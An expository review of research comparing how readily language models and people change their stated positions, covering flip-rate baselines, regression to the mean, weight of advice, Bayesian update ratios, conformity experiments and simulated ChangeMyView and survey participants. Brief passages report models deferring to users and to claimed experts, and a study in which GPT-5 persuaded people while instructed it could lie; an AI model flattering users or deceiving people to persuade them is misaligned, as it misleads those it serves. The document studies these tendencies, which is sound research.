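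Other researchers have measured the instability without settling its cause. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) divided the variation in Americans' answers on prominent issues into three parts. About one-seventh reflected general ideology, three-sevenths reflected stable views specific to the person and the issue, and three-sevenths did not persist when researchers asked again. The unstable part includes both measurement error and non-attitudes. According to a PPC Land news report, *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, Jenke and King found that people change their survey answers at a rate of 23%, about the same as an estimate from 75 years earlier. They ran nine tests of the measurement-error explanation, and better questions did not lower the rate.

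A control group corrects for the instability whatever its cause, but the cause affects how to interpret the instability. If poor questions explain people's inconsistent answers, they may also explain models' inconsistent answers. Researchers could test this by averaging a model's answers over many wordings, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did with people.

The 35% is too high a baseline for a ten-minute conversation. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, 2.4% of one control group and under 1% of another crossed the midpoint. Those participants could remember what they had just answered, and many had started far from the midpoint. A model asked again in a new conversation, without access to its earlier answer, is in that respect more like someone interviewed two years later.

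### Regression to the mean

Direction-aligned change can show a sizeable effect where there was none, because it counts a chance return towards 50 as successful persuasion. Suppose a model has no leaning on a question, and its ratings vary at random around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If its first rating is 58 or 42, the next will be 50 on average, and in either case the formula records 8 points of successful persuasion.

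Wherever the first rating falls, the expected change is its distance from 50. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the average distance is

σ × √(2 ÷ π) ≈ 0.8σ

where σ is the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10, the measure shows 8 points of persuasion although nobody has argued. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of a result that was extreme by chance to be followed by a more ordinary one.

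The error shrinks quickly as the model's average rating moves away from 50, because the first rating then rarely falls on the wrong side of 50 by chance. If the average is m points from 50, the expected error is 2σφ(m ÷ σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table gives the expected error for a standard deviation (σ) of 10.

| Model's average rating | Apparent persuasion with no argument |
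|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 points |
| 60 | 4.8 points |
| 70 | 1.1 points |
| 80 | 0.1 points |

A control group solves the problem because its ratings contain the same error. Researchers can also ask the question twice before the argument, using one answer to decide which side the target is on and the other to measure the change. Or they can assign the persuader a side in advance and count movement towards that side, whatever the target's first rating was.

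Choosing questions on which two models disagree can produce a similar error. Suppose GPT-5 would give the same answer as Claude 90% of the time on some dilemma. The other 10% of the time, they disagree by chance, and the researcher selects the dilemma for a debate. When the researcher asks again after the debate, GPT-5 will most likely return to its usual answer, and Claude will appear to have persuaded it. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting new pre-debate answers after choosing the questions.

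### What the missing control means for the debates

Geng and colleagues report no condition, in the main text or the appendix, in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. For the political questions, they tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, and GPT-5's average was 5.3% (p = 0.026). Because a share can't be negative, any random variation in the answers pushes it above zero. The test is therefore evidence that some answers changed, but it can't show whether the texts caused the changes.

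In principle, chance alone could produce figures like those for GPT-5 in the debates. Suppose a model ignored every argument and tossed a coin to choose between ratings of 20 and 80. Half of its answers would change sides, and each change would count as 60 points, so its average direction-aligned change would be 30 points. GPT-5's figures were 54.7% and 29.2 points.

GPT-5 probably wasn't answering like this. Its flip rate varied from 54.7% in debates to 72.7% when the persuader offered facts. The baseline should be much the same for all six kinds of conversation, so it can't explain that difference. When Geng and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Claude across the six, flip rates differed between techniques by more than would be likely by chance (p = 0.0037). At least some of the change must therefore have come from the conversations.

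The experiment in which models did their own research on the web offers a rough check for the political questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers on average, and none for five of the 14 books and other texts, which suggests that asking again is not enough to change many of its answers. The other models changed between 5.3% and 10.8%. Subtracting these figures, as a generous estimate of the baseline, from the flip rates after reading leaves 16.4 percentage points for Grok 4, 11.8 for GPT-5, 7.8 for Claude, 3.5 for Gemini, 2.1 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for GPT-OSS. AIhub's summary is therefore probably mostly right to attribute Grok's changes to the text it was given. The evidence that reading changed the answers of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS is weak. The estimate is rough because Qwen's results show that additional text can also make a model's answers more stable.

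The ratings on the political questions show no sign of a large error from regression to the mean either. The average shift for GPT-5 and Grok was within 2 points of zero after every progressive text. If these figures use the direction-aligned formula, a large error would have produced a positive shift. However, both models already leaned progressive, so the texts may have pushed them further from 50 and hidden some of the error.

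None of these results gives the baseline for the debates, which used different questions, chosen because models disagreed on them. To show how much the debate results depend on the baseline, the table uses three of GPT-4o's baselines, only as trial values, subtracting each from every model's flip rate.

| Model | Flip rate in debate | If the baseline were 8.8% | If it were 16.7% | If it were 37.0% |
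|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 45.9 points | 38.0 points | 17.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 35.6 points | 27.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 16.1 points | 8.2 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 15.6 points | 7.7 points | −12.6 points |

GPT-5's flip rate stays well above zero in every column, while the effect on Claude and GPT-OSS could be moderate, small or absent. The four models probably also have different baselines, so even their order is uncertain. GPT-5 may have changed more answers than Claude partly because its answers to these questions were less stable to begin with. Measuring the baselines would take much less work than the original experiment, because asking the 60 questions three more times would require 180 answers per model and no debates.

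## Matching the arguments, the evidence and the pressure

A large change of mind is reasonable if the evidence is strong. Someone who is fairly sure that a city lies at 25 degrees north, and then finds 17 degrees in an atlas, should give up the first answer entirely. A flip rate of 54.7% could therefore come from a model that changes its stance too easily or from one that was given good arguments.

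Researchers can give every target the same arguments. Suttle and Lillis gave each of their randomly generated prompts to all 20 of the model configurations that acted as judges, so differences between the judges can't come from differences in what they read. By contrast, each of the debates that Geng and colleagues ran took its own course. But researchers who use identical arguments can only tell which target moves further. To tell whether a target moves too far, they have to relate the change to the input. Weight of advice does this for numerical estimates, and the Bayesian update ratio does it for confidence.

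### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask someone for an estimate, present an adviser's estimate and invite a revision. They then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 jellybeans, hears 1,000 from an adviser and settles on 700, they have moved 100 of the 400 between their guess and the adviser's, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 for a person who ignores the adviser and 1 for a person who adopts the adviser's figure.

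In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 samples with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The average was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those who sounded expert. Statistical checks suggested that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower.

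Whether 0.39 is too little depends on the adviser. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the expected squared error smallest is

w = σ_p² ÷ (σ_p² + σ_a²)

where σ_p is the typical size of the person's error and σ_a that of the adviser's. Two equally good judges should meet in the middle, which is why Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight. An adviser whose errors are typically half as large deserves 0.8, so even the 0.48 that people give to apparent experts may be too low.

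Giving advice less weight can be a mistake, though. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. For the jars of beans, the advice ranged from far too low to far too high, but even advice that was too low could improve a guess that was lower still. Warnings and similar additions to the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was bad, but generally also when it was good.

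An average weight of 0.39 could mean that everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice, or that 39% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average and hides any backfire.

Experiments on models have produced a few comparable figures. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models estimated figures in an audit after reading management's explanation of a discrepancy. The researchers expressed each estimate as a percentage of the gap in that case, with the audit team's expectation at 100%. When the explanation had no supporting documents, GPT-6 stayed at 100% in every setting, and the other models stayed between 83% and 97%. The models revised their estimates when the researchers added three documents supporting the explanation. A neutral second request barely changed the estimates in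 ten of the settings. These models therefore responded much more to evidence than to an unsupported explanation or a repeated request.

A weight calculated in the same way for people and models may not mean the same thing for both. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a "social weight" to people and to agents run on Llama 3.3 70B, all working in pairs. People with a higher weight were slightly less inclined to claim credit for successes but refuse blame for failures. Among the agents, this link was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners had started. One reason may be that the agents rated their own responsibility at the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, whereas people used all five levels.

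### The Bayesian update ratio

Weight of advice needs a number to move towards. For a choice between two answers, researchers can instead measure how much the target's confidence changes and compare this with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

Bayesian update ratio = observed change in confidence ÷ change prescribed by Bayes' rule

A ratio of 1 is exactly right, below 1 is too little and above 1 too much.

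Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this ratio with geography questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. A model chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then gave another model's response to the same question and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could choose whether its response agreed, disagreed or was neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer.

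The researchers also varied whether the model could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. This can't be done with people, because they remember what they said a minute ago. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two options, which they rescaled using 40,000 other questions to match how often the model was right.

The calculation is short. Take a model that is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time and disagrees. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, or the reverse, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The model's confidence in its first answer should therefore become

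0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.56

a drop of about 19 points. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, couldn't see its first answer, its average ratio for opposing advice was 2.58. A ratio of that size would turn the 19 points into 48 and leave the model at about 27%. For advice that agreed with the model, the ratio was only 1.095.

Part of this asymmetry arises because the percentage scale stops at 100. Agreement from the same adviser should raise the 75% by 12.5 points, but it can rise by at most 25, so the ratio of actual to expected change can't exceed 2 for agreement. Log-odds have no such ceiling, and using them in this example gives ratios of about 2.5 for disagreement and 1.1 for agreement. The scale therefore doesn't fully explain the overreaction to disagreement.

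A Bayesian target should switch to the adviser's answer whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than the target's confidence in its own answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, Gemma often switched even when its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that was 50% accurate, it switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser that was 60% accurate and 96% for one that was 70% accurate.

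Gemma changed its answer much less often when the prompt showed its first answer than when "xx" replaced that answer's letter. Averaged over all three kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones. With opposing advice alone, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With neutral advice, it never changed a visible answer, while the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. The no-argument baseline for the same model and questions can therefore be zero or about 12%, depending on whether the first answer is visible.

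This resistance to change applied only to Gemma's own answers. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). Gemma also wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. When asked which of two numbers was even, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own.

These two tendencies have opposite effects, and both occur in an ordinary chat, where the first answer stays in the context window. The table shows how each model's confidence in its first answer, after it received opposing advice, compares with what Bayes' rule prescribes.

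| Model | Ratio, opposing advice | Ratio, agreeing advice | Final confidence, first answer hidden | Final confidence, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 34 points too low | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 31 points too low | 25 points too low |

Both ratios come from the trials in which the model's first answer was hidden. When that answer was visible, the smaller Gemma held on to it slightly too firmly, the larger one was about right on average, and GPT-4o still yielded to advice far too much. Kumaran and colleagues report a ratio of 2.0 for the smaller Gemma in the visible case too, but only after subtracting the confidence it gained from seeing its own answer. Subtracting it is a reasonable way to isolate the response to advice, but a user would see the combined effect.

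GPT-4o's ratio of 2.44 probably also overstates its response to advice. When its answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, its confidence still ended up 15 points too low, about half the shortfall that followed opposing advice. The smaller Gemma's shortfall under the same conditions was almost exactly zero, so its ratio of 2.58 is more trustworthy.

The benchmark treats the adviser's mistakes as unrelated to the model's, but the prompt described an adviser trained on exactly the same dataset. Agreement between two models trained on the same data is weaker evidence than the benchmark assumes.

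### People usually update too little

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues used bags of poker chips to test whether people follow Bayes' rule. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but Edwards (1968) reported that people typically say between 70% and 80%, and he called this tendency to adjust too little conservatism. Since people should start at 50%, their update ratio is about 0.4 to 0.6.

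The economist Daniel Benjamin (2019) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that people do usually infer too little from evidence, particularly when there is a lot of it, though they sometimes infer too much from weak evidence. They also tend to neglect base rates, which can make the ratio of their actual change in belief to the correct change very large. If a disease affects one person in a hundred and a test is right 90% of the time, a positive result should raise the probability of disease from 1% to about 8%. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is and answers 90% has moved about 12 times as far as they should.

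So researchers have no single human update ratio to compare with Gemma's 2.58. The closest human evidence comes from studies of weight of advice, where people also usually respond too little. But those people could remember their first estimates, and among the three models in the table, only GPT-4o clearly overreacts when it has access to its first answer.

The direction of the error varies between tasks for models as well. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted Edwards's method to conversations. In one task, a model watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each stage. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads should be

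(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

so 6 heads in 8 flips should give 70%. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The wording may explain some of this overshooting. The prompt asked for a prediction, and a model that correctly thinks heads has a 70% chance could still put nearly all its probability on the answer "heads", because that is the better guess.

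In another of these tasks, models read a stranger's film ratings and had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was. Larger models did better, but all of them were less confident in the right type than Bayes' rule prescribes, although the Bayesian calculation used somewhat more information than the models had. The models that overshot in the coin task therefore undershot in this one. All seven models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are older than Gemma 3, so the results don't show how the newest models update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on what they read, but it concludes that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

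### Contradiction without argument

Kumaran's adviser disagreed without giving reasons. For targets that someone only contradicts or outvotes, the right human comparison is research on conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat in a group whose other members secretly worked for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, and on some trials all the others chose the same wrong line. Participants went along with them about 37% of the time, while people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found more conformity with larger majorities, and less in later American studies than in those of the 1950s.

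An effect of some 36 percentage points is far larger than any in the research on campaigns, where contact before a general election wins over perhaps one voter in 800. A researcher who tells a model that everyone else disagrees, and then compares its flip rate with the effect of a leaflet, will make the model look unusually easy to sway, but Asch's participants would have looked that way by the same comparison.

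In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) ran an experiment closer to Asch's on four models. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question and a sentence with the answer given by one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models, without their reasons. Members of a group always gave the same answer. The table shows how often the models answered wrongly with no group and when nine others had all given the wrong answer.

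| Questions | Wrong with no group, lowest and highest model | Wrong after nine language models | Wrong after nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10% to 12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 4% to 11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgements | 13% to 38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Nine friends had almost the same effect on the tested models as nine language models did. On reading comprehension, either group raised the error rate by only about 5 points, while experts raised it by about 25. Asch's participants went along with ordinary strangers much more often, even though they could see the right answer. But they had to disagree out loud with people in the same room, whereas the tested models read one sentence of text.

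Following experts to a wrong answer can also be rational. If a model assigns 90% probability to its answer, and then nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time all disagree with it, the model should abandon that answer almost completely. Each expert multiplies the odds against the answer by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so all nine multiply them by about 2,050. In the experiment the groups were right only half the time, but the models had no access to that information.

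The same reasoning can turn a measured shift into an implied level of trust. Bajaj and Tiganj found that when nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B moved towards it by 7.97 on average. For nine language models the shift was 3.70, and for nine friends 2.31. If the nine count as independent, the accuracy a that Llama implicitly assigned to each one satisfies

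9 × ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) = shift in log-odds

This puts Llama's trust at 71% for an expert, 60% for a language model and 56% for a friend, so Llama doesn't look gullible. But these figures assume that its raw probabilities are reliable. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's raw scores by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy, and the same correction would reduce Llama's trust in an expert to 57%.

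Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which other people's answers serve as evidence, from normative influence, in which people agree to fit in. Asch's experiment mixes the two, since the answers of a room full of people with normal eyesight are evidence about the length of a line. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that models face no embarrassment, and suggest that models have learned to treat the word "expert" as a sign of strong evidence or to defer to it. To separate argument from pressure, an experiment needs to vary them independently, for example by having the same adviser disagree with and without giving reasons. When Hao and colleagues did something similar with copies of GPT-4o, the other copies' answers changed more than their reasoning did.

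### Dose

The amount of persuasion also has to match, but the comparison depends on whether it is measured in turns, words or minutes. Some models read 80,000 words before answering political questions, which would take a person about five and a half hours at 240 words a minute. If time is matched instead, a model could read far more than a person, or have only a very short chat if the time it spends replying also counts.

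Turns seem the fairest unit for comparing conversations of different lengths, although dividing by them assumes that every turn has the same effect. British adults who disagreed with an AI persuader moved 15.2 points in an average of seven turns, and GPT-5 moved 29.2 points in ten rounds of debate. GPT-5 moved about 90% more in total but about 35% more per turn (2.9 points, compared with 2.2 for people). Geng and colleagues found that stated positions mostly shifted early, so three more turns might have added little to the human result, and comparing the totals could be more accurate. A better experiment would record people's and models' ratings after every turn and compare them after the same number of turns.

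A longer conversation also doesn't necessarily contain more evidence. If two independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time disagree with a target who is 75% confident, the target's confidence should fall to about 36%. If one such adviser disagrees twice in the same words, it should fall only to 56%, because the repetition adds no evidence. If the target's confidence keeps falling anyway, as happens with some models, the total number of turns measures pressure rather than evidence. Counting distinct claims would better measure the argument a target has received, though it would still give a decisive fact and a trivial one the same weight.

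How the evidence arrives can also affect a model's estimates. When Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips all at once instead of one per turn, the small models sometimes produced visibly different estimates, but the difference was smaller in larger models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates during games became smaller and less Bayesian as the interaction went on. It measured this as a correlation between the observed and prescribed updates, which differs from the update ratio because a model that always moved three times as far as prescribed would still have a perfect correlation.

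### Questions with no agreed strength of evidence

Neither ratio can show whether GPT-5 changed its position too readily on the street artists who wanted to perform without all their permits. Researchers could still calculate a weight of advice. If a model first rates the performance at 80, its opponent starts at 20 and the model ends at 55, the model has moved 25 of the 60 points between them, a weight of 0.42. But treating 0.5 as the rational weight assumes that there is a correct value and that the average of two estimates is likely to be close to it, and nobody has shown that the midpoint between two moral positions is closer to the truth than either position.

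The human average also depends on the kind of question. Bailey and colleagues found that when people had no useful information about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on objective questions and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. The subjective or uncertain questions included sales forecasts and ratings of doctors, which are still quite different from moral dilemmas. The difference suggests that even a model that behaved just as people do would seem to give advice too much weight on disputed questions if it were compared with the overall human average of 0.39.

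Besides the distance a stance moved, researchers applying Bayes' rule need to know how likely someone was to meet the argument if the performance should go ahead, and how likely if it shouldn't. A debater told to oppose the performance will argue against it in either case, so the argument's existence is almost no evidence. The argument may include facts that researchers can check, such as how many neighbours have complained. But reasonable people differ on how much a neighbour's sleep should count against free expression.

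One partial solution is to judge each target by its own estimates. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model how probable a claim is before it sees the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. From those answers it calculates

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ P(E)

where X is the claim, E is the evidence and P* is the confidence that the model ought to have afterwards by its own lights. Comparing this with the confidence that the model actually reports shows whether it has moved further than its own estimates justify. *BASIL* applies the method to facts and future events. For a moral argument, researchers could ask people and models to rate its strength before they say whether it has changed their minds, and check whether larger changes follow the arguments they rated higher. Two targets could both pass this test and still move very different distances, because one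 of them is more impressed by the argument.

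## Experiments that give people and models the same material

Some researchers have shown people and language models the same arguments, which avoids the problem of comparing responses to unequal ones. They mostly wanted to know whether models can stand in for human participants, who cost more and take longer to recruit. Most of the models were therefore playing a person, which limits what we can learn from the results about how easily models change their own stances.

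### Replies that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these awards as a record of which arguments had persuaded people. They took replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and matched each with a reply to the same post that had earned none, which gave them 3,016 pairs. They then showed eight models each post with one reply at a time, and prompted each model to say, as the author of the post, whether the reply had changed its view.

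The models agreed with the real posters only a little more often than chance. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% regardless of how often a model outputs "yes", and kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to agreement with the posters on about 54% and 59% of the replies.

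Although the models made similar numbers of mistakes, they made different kinds. The share of replies that a model accepted is

50% − effective replies it rejected + ineffective replies it accepted

with both kinds of mistake counted as a share of all replies. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected 30.9% and wrongly accepted 13.4%, so it accepted 32.5% overall. The table gives this figure for three models, calculated from their error rates, and shows how often each accepted replies that had or hadn't persuaded the poster.

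| Judge | Accepted, of replies that earned a delta | Accepted, of replies that didn't | Accepted, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posters | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38.2% | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 56.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |

The posters' 50% comes from how Chen and colleagues built the pairs and doesn't measure how persuadable people are, so the table can't show that Gemini is easier to persuade than a person or that GLM is harder. Gemini accepted replies far more often than GLM but was no better at distinguishing the ones that had worked. It accepted effective replies 9 percentage points more often than ineffective ones, compared with 11 points for GLM.

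The low agreement also doesn't prove that models respond to arguments in an unusual way. Each delta records one person's reaction, and someone else with the same opinion might have reacted differently. The experiment didn't measure how often other people would agree with the poster. Some of the "ineffective" replies may also have persuaded the poster later in the exchange, as Chen and colleagues point out. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.55 for pairs of models, which is better evidence of a difference.

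Both posters and models were more likely to accept long replies and replies with links. Replies that shared few words with the original post were more likely to persuade posters (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no association) but less likely to persuade models (0.91). Confident words such as "certainly" helped a little with posters and made no reliable difference to models. Models were more likely to be persuaded when the original post used "I" and "my" often, and less likely when it was long. A long post may give a model more of a position to defend, whereas the poster held the opinion however short the post was.

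Appeals to emotion seemed to work less well on models than on posters. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters, while the models accepted them 24% of the time on average. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agreement between models and posters was about the same for claims of fact, value and policy.

Changing the model's role had a much larger effect than any of these features. In a second version, the models read the same posts and replies as outside observers and predicted whether the poster had changed their mind. All eight said yes less often than when they played the poster. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 79.6% to 20.4%, a larger difference than that between Gemini and GLM in the first version. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to accept the challenge because it comes from the user,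 and models tend to agree with users. People usually show the opposite bias, expecting a message to influence others more than themselves.

### One simulated participant for each person

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, used comments from the same forum but surveyed people before and after they read them. They asked 391 British adults about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts as a way to decide football matches, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments and rated it again. Six models then simulated every participant. Each model was given the person's first rating, demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, along with the same comments, and predicted the second rating.

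The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but when they changed a rating, they usually moved it less. The models therefore seem more malleable than people if a researcher counts changed ratings, but less malleable if the researcher looks at the size of each change. When the unchanged ratings are included, the models' average movement was slightly larger. The person and the model had the same scale, comments and starting position, so differences in these can't explain the pattern.

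Even the wording of the statement could reverse the comparison. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form, so some rated the claim that everyone should receive a basic income and others rated its opposite. The table shows how far average support for a basic income fell after the comments, counting each step on the five-point scale as 25 scale points.

| | After a statement in favour | After a statement against |
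|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5 points | 1.3 points |

Both models moved further than people when the statement was favourable, but much less when it was unfavourable. They seem to have shifted away from whichever statement they were shown, which added to the fall with the favourable statement and offset it with the unfavourable one. An experiment with only one wording would have given a misleading answer about whether people or models move further.

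The models also failed to predict which comments people found most convincing. The correlation between their rankings and those of the people they simulated was close to zero for all six models. People's rankings differed from each other more than those from different simulations run on a single model. This supports the suspicion that part of the disagreement on ChangeMyView comes from differences between people.

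When given a person's real first rating, five of the six models predicted the second without an overall bias towards one side, but their average error was still between 16 and 20 scale points, depending on the model. All six did badly when they had to guess the first rating from the personal details. They produced too few strong opinions, and their second ratings also differed systematically from people's. Pohl and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models change ratings so often because they tend to treat the option to change as a cue to do so. They also cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which simulated participants moved towards an adviser's estimate far more readily than people did and rarely kept their own.

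*DEBATE* (2025) collected public messages and private ratings from 2,788 Americans, who discussed 107 topics in 697 groups. When language models played the group members, their opinions converged much more than the people's did. Further training on the human discussions reduced this extra convergence, but the models still didn't update their beliefs as people had.

### People's beliefs after every message

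Most of these results come from comparing a rating before persuasion with one after it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also collected a rating after each of the persuader's messages. On the study's platform, PersuasionTrace, American participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 and were then paired with GPT-5, which argued against their side. GPT-5's instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to 300 characters.

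The most detailed results come from 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" for four turns. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, changing by an average of 0.039 in GPT-5's direction. The other 40 changed by an average of 0.437. Their ratings shifted a lot early on, moved partway back and then settled.

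The two groups may not represent two kinds of people. An algorithm set to find two clusters will find them even in a smooth spread of results, and Moore and colleagues say the division mainly reflects how far people moved overall. People with high initial ratings were also more likely to be in the group that moved further, perhaps partly because their ratings had more room to fall.

The paper doesn't state the unit of these changes, but elsewhere it writes ratings as fractions of the 0 to 100 scale, so 0.437 most likely means 43.7 points. On that reading, the average for all 84 people is

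(44 × 3.9 + 40 × 43.7) ÷ 84 = 22.9 points

GPT-5's own ratings moved 29.2 points when it was the target in debates. The formula matches direction-aligned change except for a person who starts at exactly 50, whom GPT-5 tries to move upwards. By this measure, GPT-5 moved about 1.3 times as far as people did when GPT-5 argued with them, but the experiments differed in almost everything else.

| | People | GPT-5 |
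|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 22.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Sample | 84 people, one conversation each | One model, 60 questions, three debates on each |
| Subject | One claim about social media | Moral dilemmas and safety queries on which models disagreed |
| Persuader | GPT-5, told to persuade and free to lie | Another model, invited to argue for its own view |
| Amount of persuasion | Four short messages | Ten rounds of debate |
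| No-argument baseline | None for this group | None |

The 22.9 points come from a single claim, and a different claim could have given a very different result. The margin of error for this claim is at least 4 points either way, the value it would have if everyone in a group had moved by the same amount. People also received much less persuasion than GPT-5 did, only about 200 words across four 300-character messages. British adults who read a single message of about 200 words moved about 7 points, though that average includes people who already agreed with the message.

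Some of the 22.9 points may not be due to GPT-5's arguments. People may have changed their ratings because the survey kept asking for them, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. Regression to the mean probably explains little of the change. If a person's rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points, as estimated earlier from a control group, the error from regression is at most about 3 points, and only for people who start near the middle. Only 22 of the 84 people started between 35 and 65.

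Moore and colleagues had a small control group of nine people who talked to GPT-5 about something unrelated to the claim they were rating, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Three other groups, which discussed standard debate topics, decisions in their own lives, or debate topics by voice, each moved significantly further than the control group. This is good evidence that GPT-5's arguments can move people, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from the 22.9 points.

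GPT-5's appeals to its own credibility seem to have made it less persuasive. Among the 32 people who discussed standard debate topics in writing, those who received more of these appeals changed their views less. Moore and colleagues found the same association in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. They describe the result as exploratory, and it is only a correlation. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, replies that combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals were more persuasive to both posters and models. But the credibility appeals there included references to outside authorities, which may work differently from a persuader's claims about itself.

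### Repeating a claim without arguing for it

Moore and colleagues also put language models in the participant's place. Each conversation began with a question and answer that gave the model a starting rating. The persuader was either GPT-5 or a program that repeated the same sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true or false. The repeated sentence moved an ordinary language model 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. For a second version, whose prompt also described how related beliefs affected the claim, the difference was 9.8 points.

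These figures count movement in either direction, so some of it may not be persuasion. In the paper's main example, the claim is that governments should have the right to censor the internet, and the ordinary model starts with a rating of 3. The rating stays at 3 after GPT-5's arguments but rises to 92 after the repeated sentence. However, the example is labelled as one in which the persuader opposed the claim, so the persuader should have repeated that the claim is false. If the label is right, the model moved away from the persuader's position. It may have rated its agreement with the sentence it had just read instead of with the original claim.

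A separate comparison that takes direction into account suggests that the effect is real. Moore and colleagues tested the repeated sentence against five leading models as persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sentence ranked second out of six when the target was the ordinary model, first when it was the version that had information about related beliefs, and last when it was a model the researchers built to calculate its beliefs step by step from the arguments it received. Anyone who used an ordinary model to find out what persuades people could therefore conclude that arguments aren't worth making.

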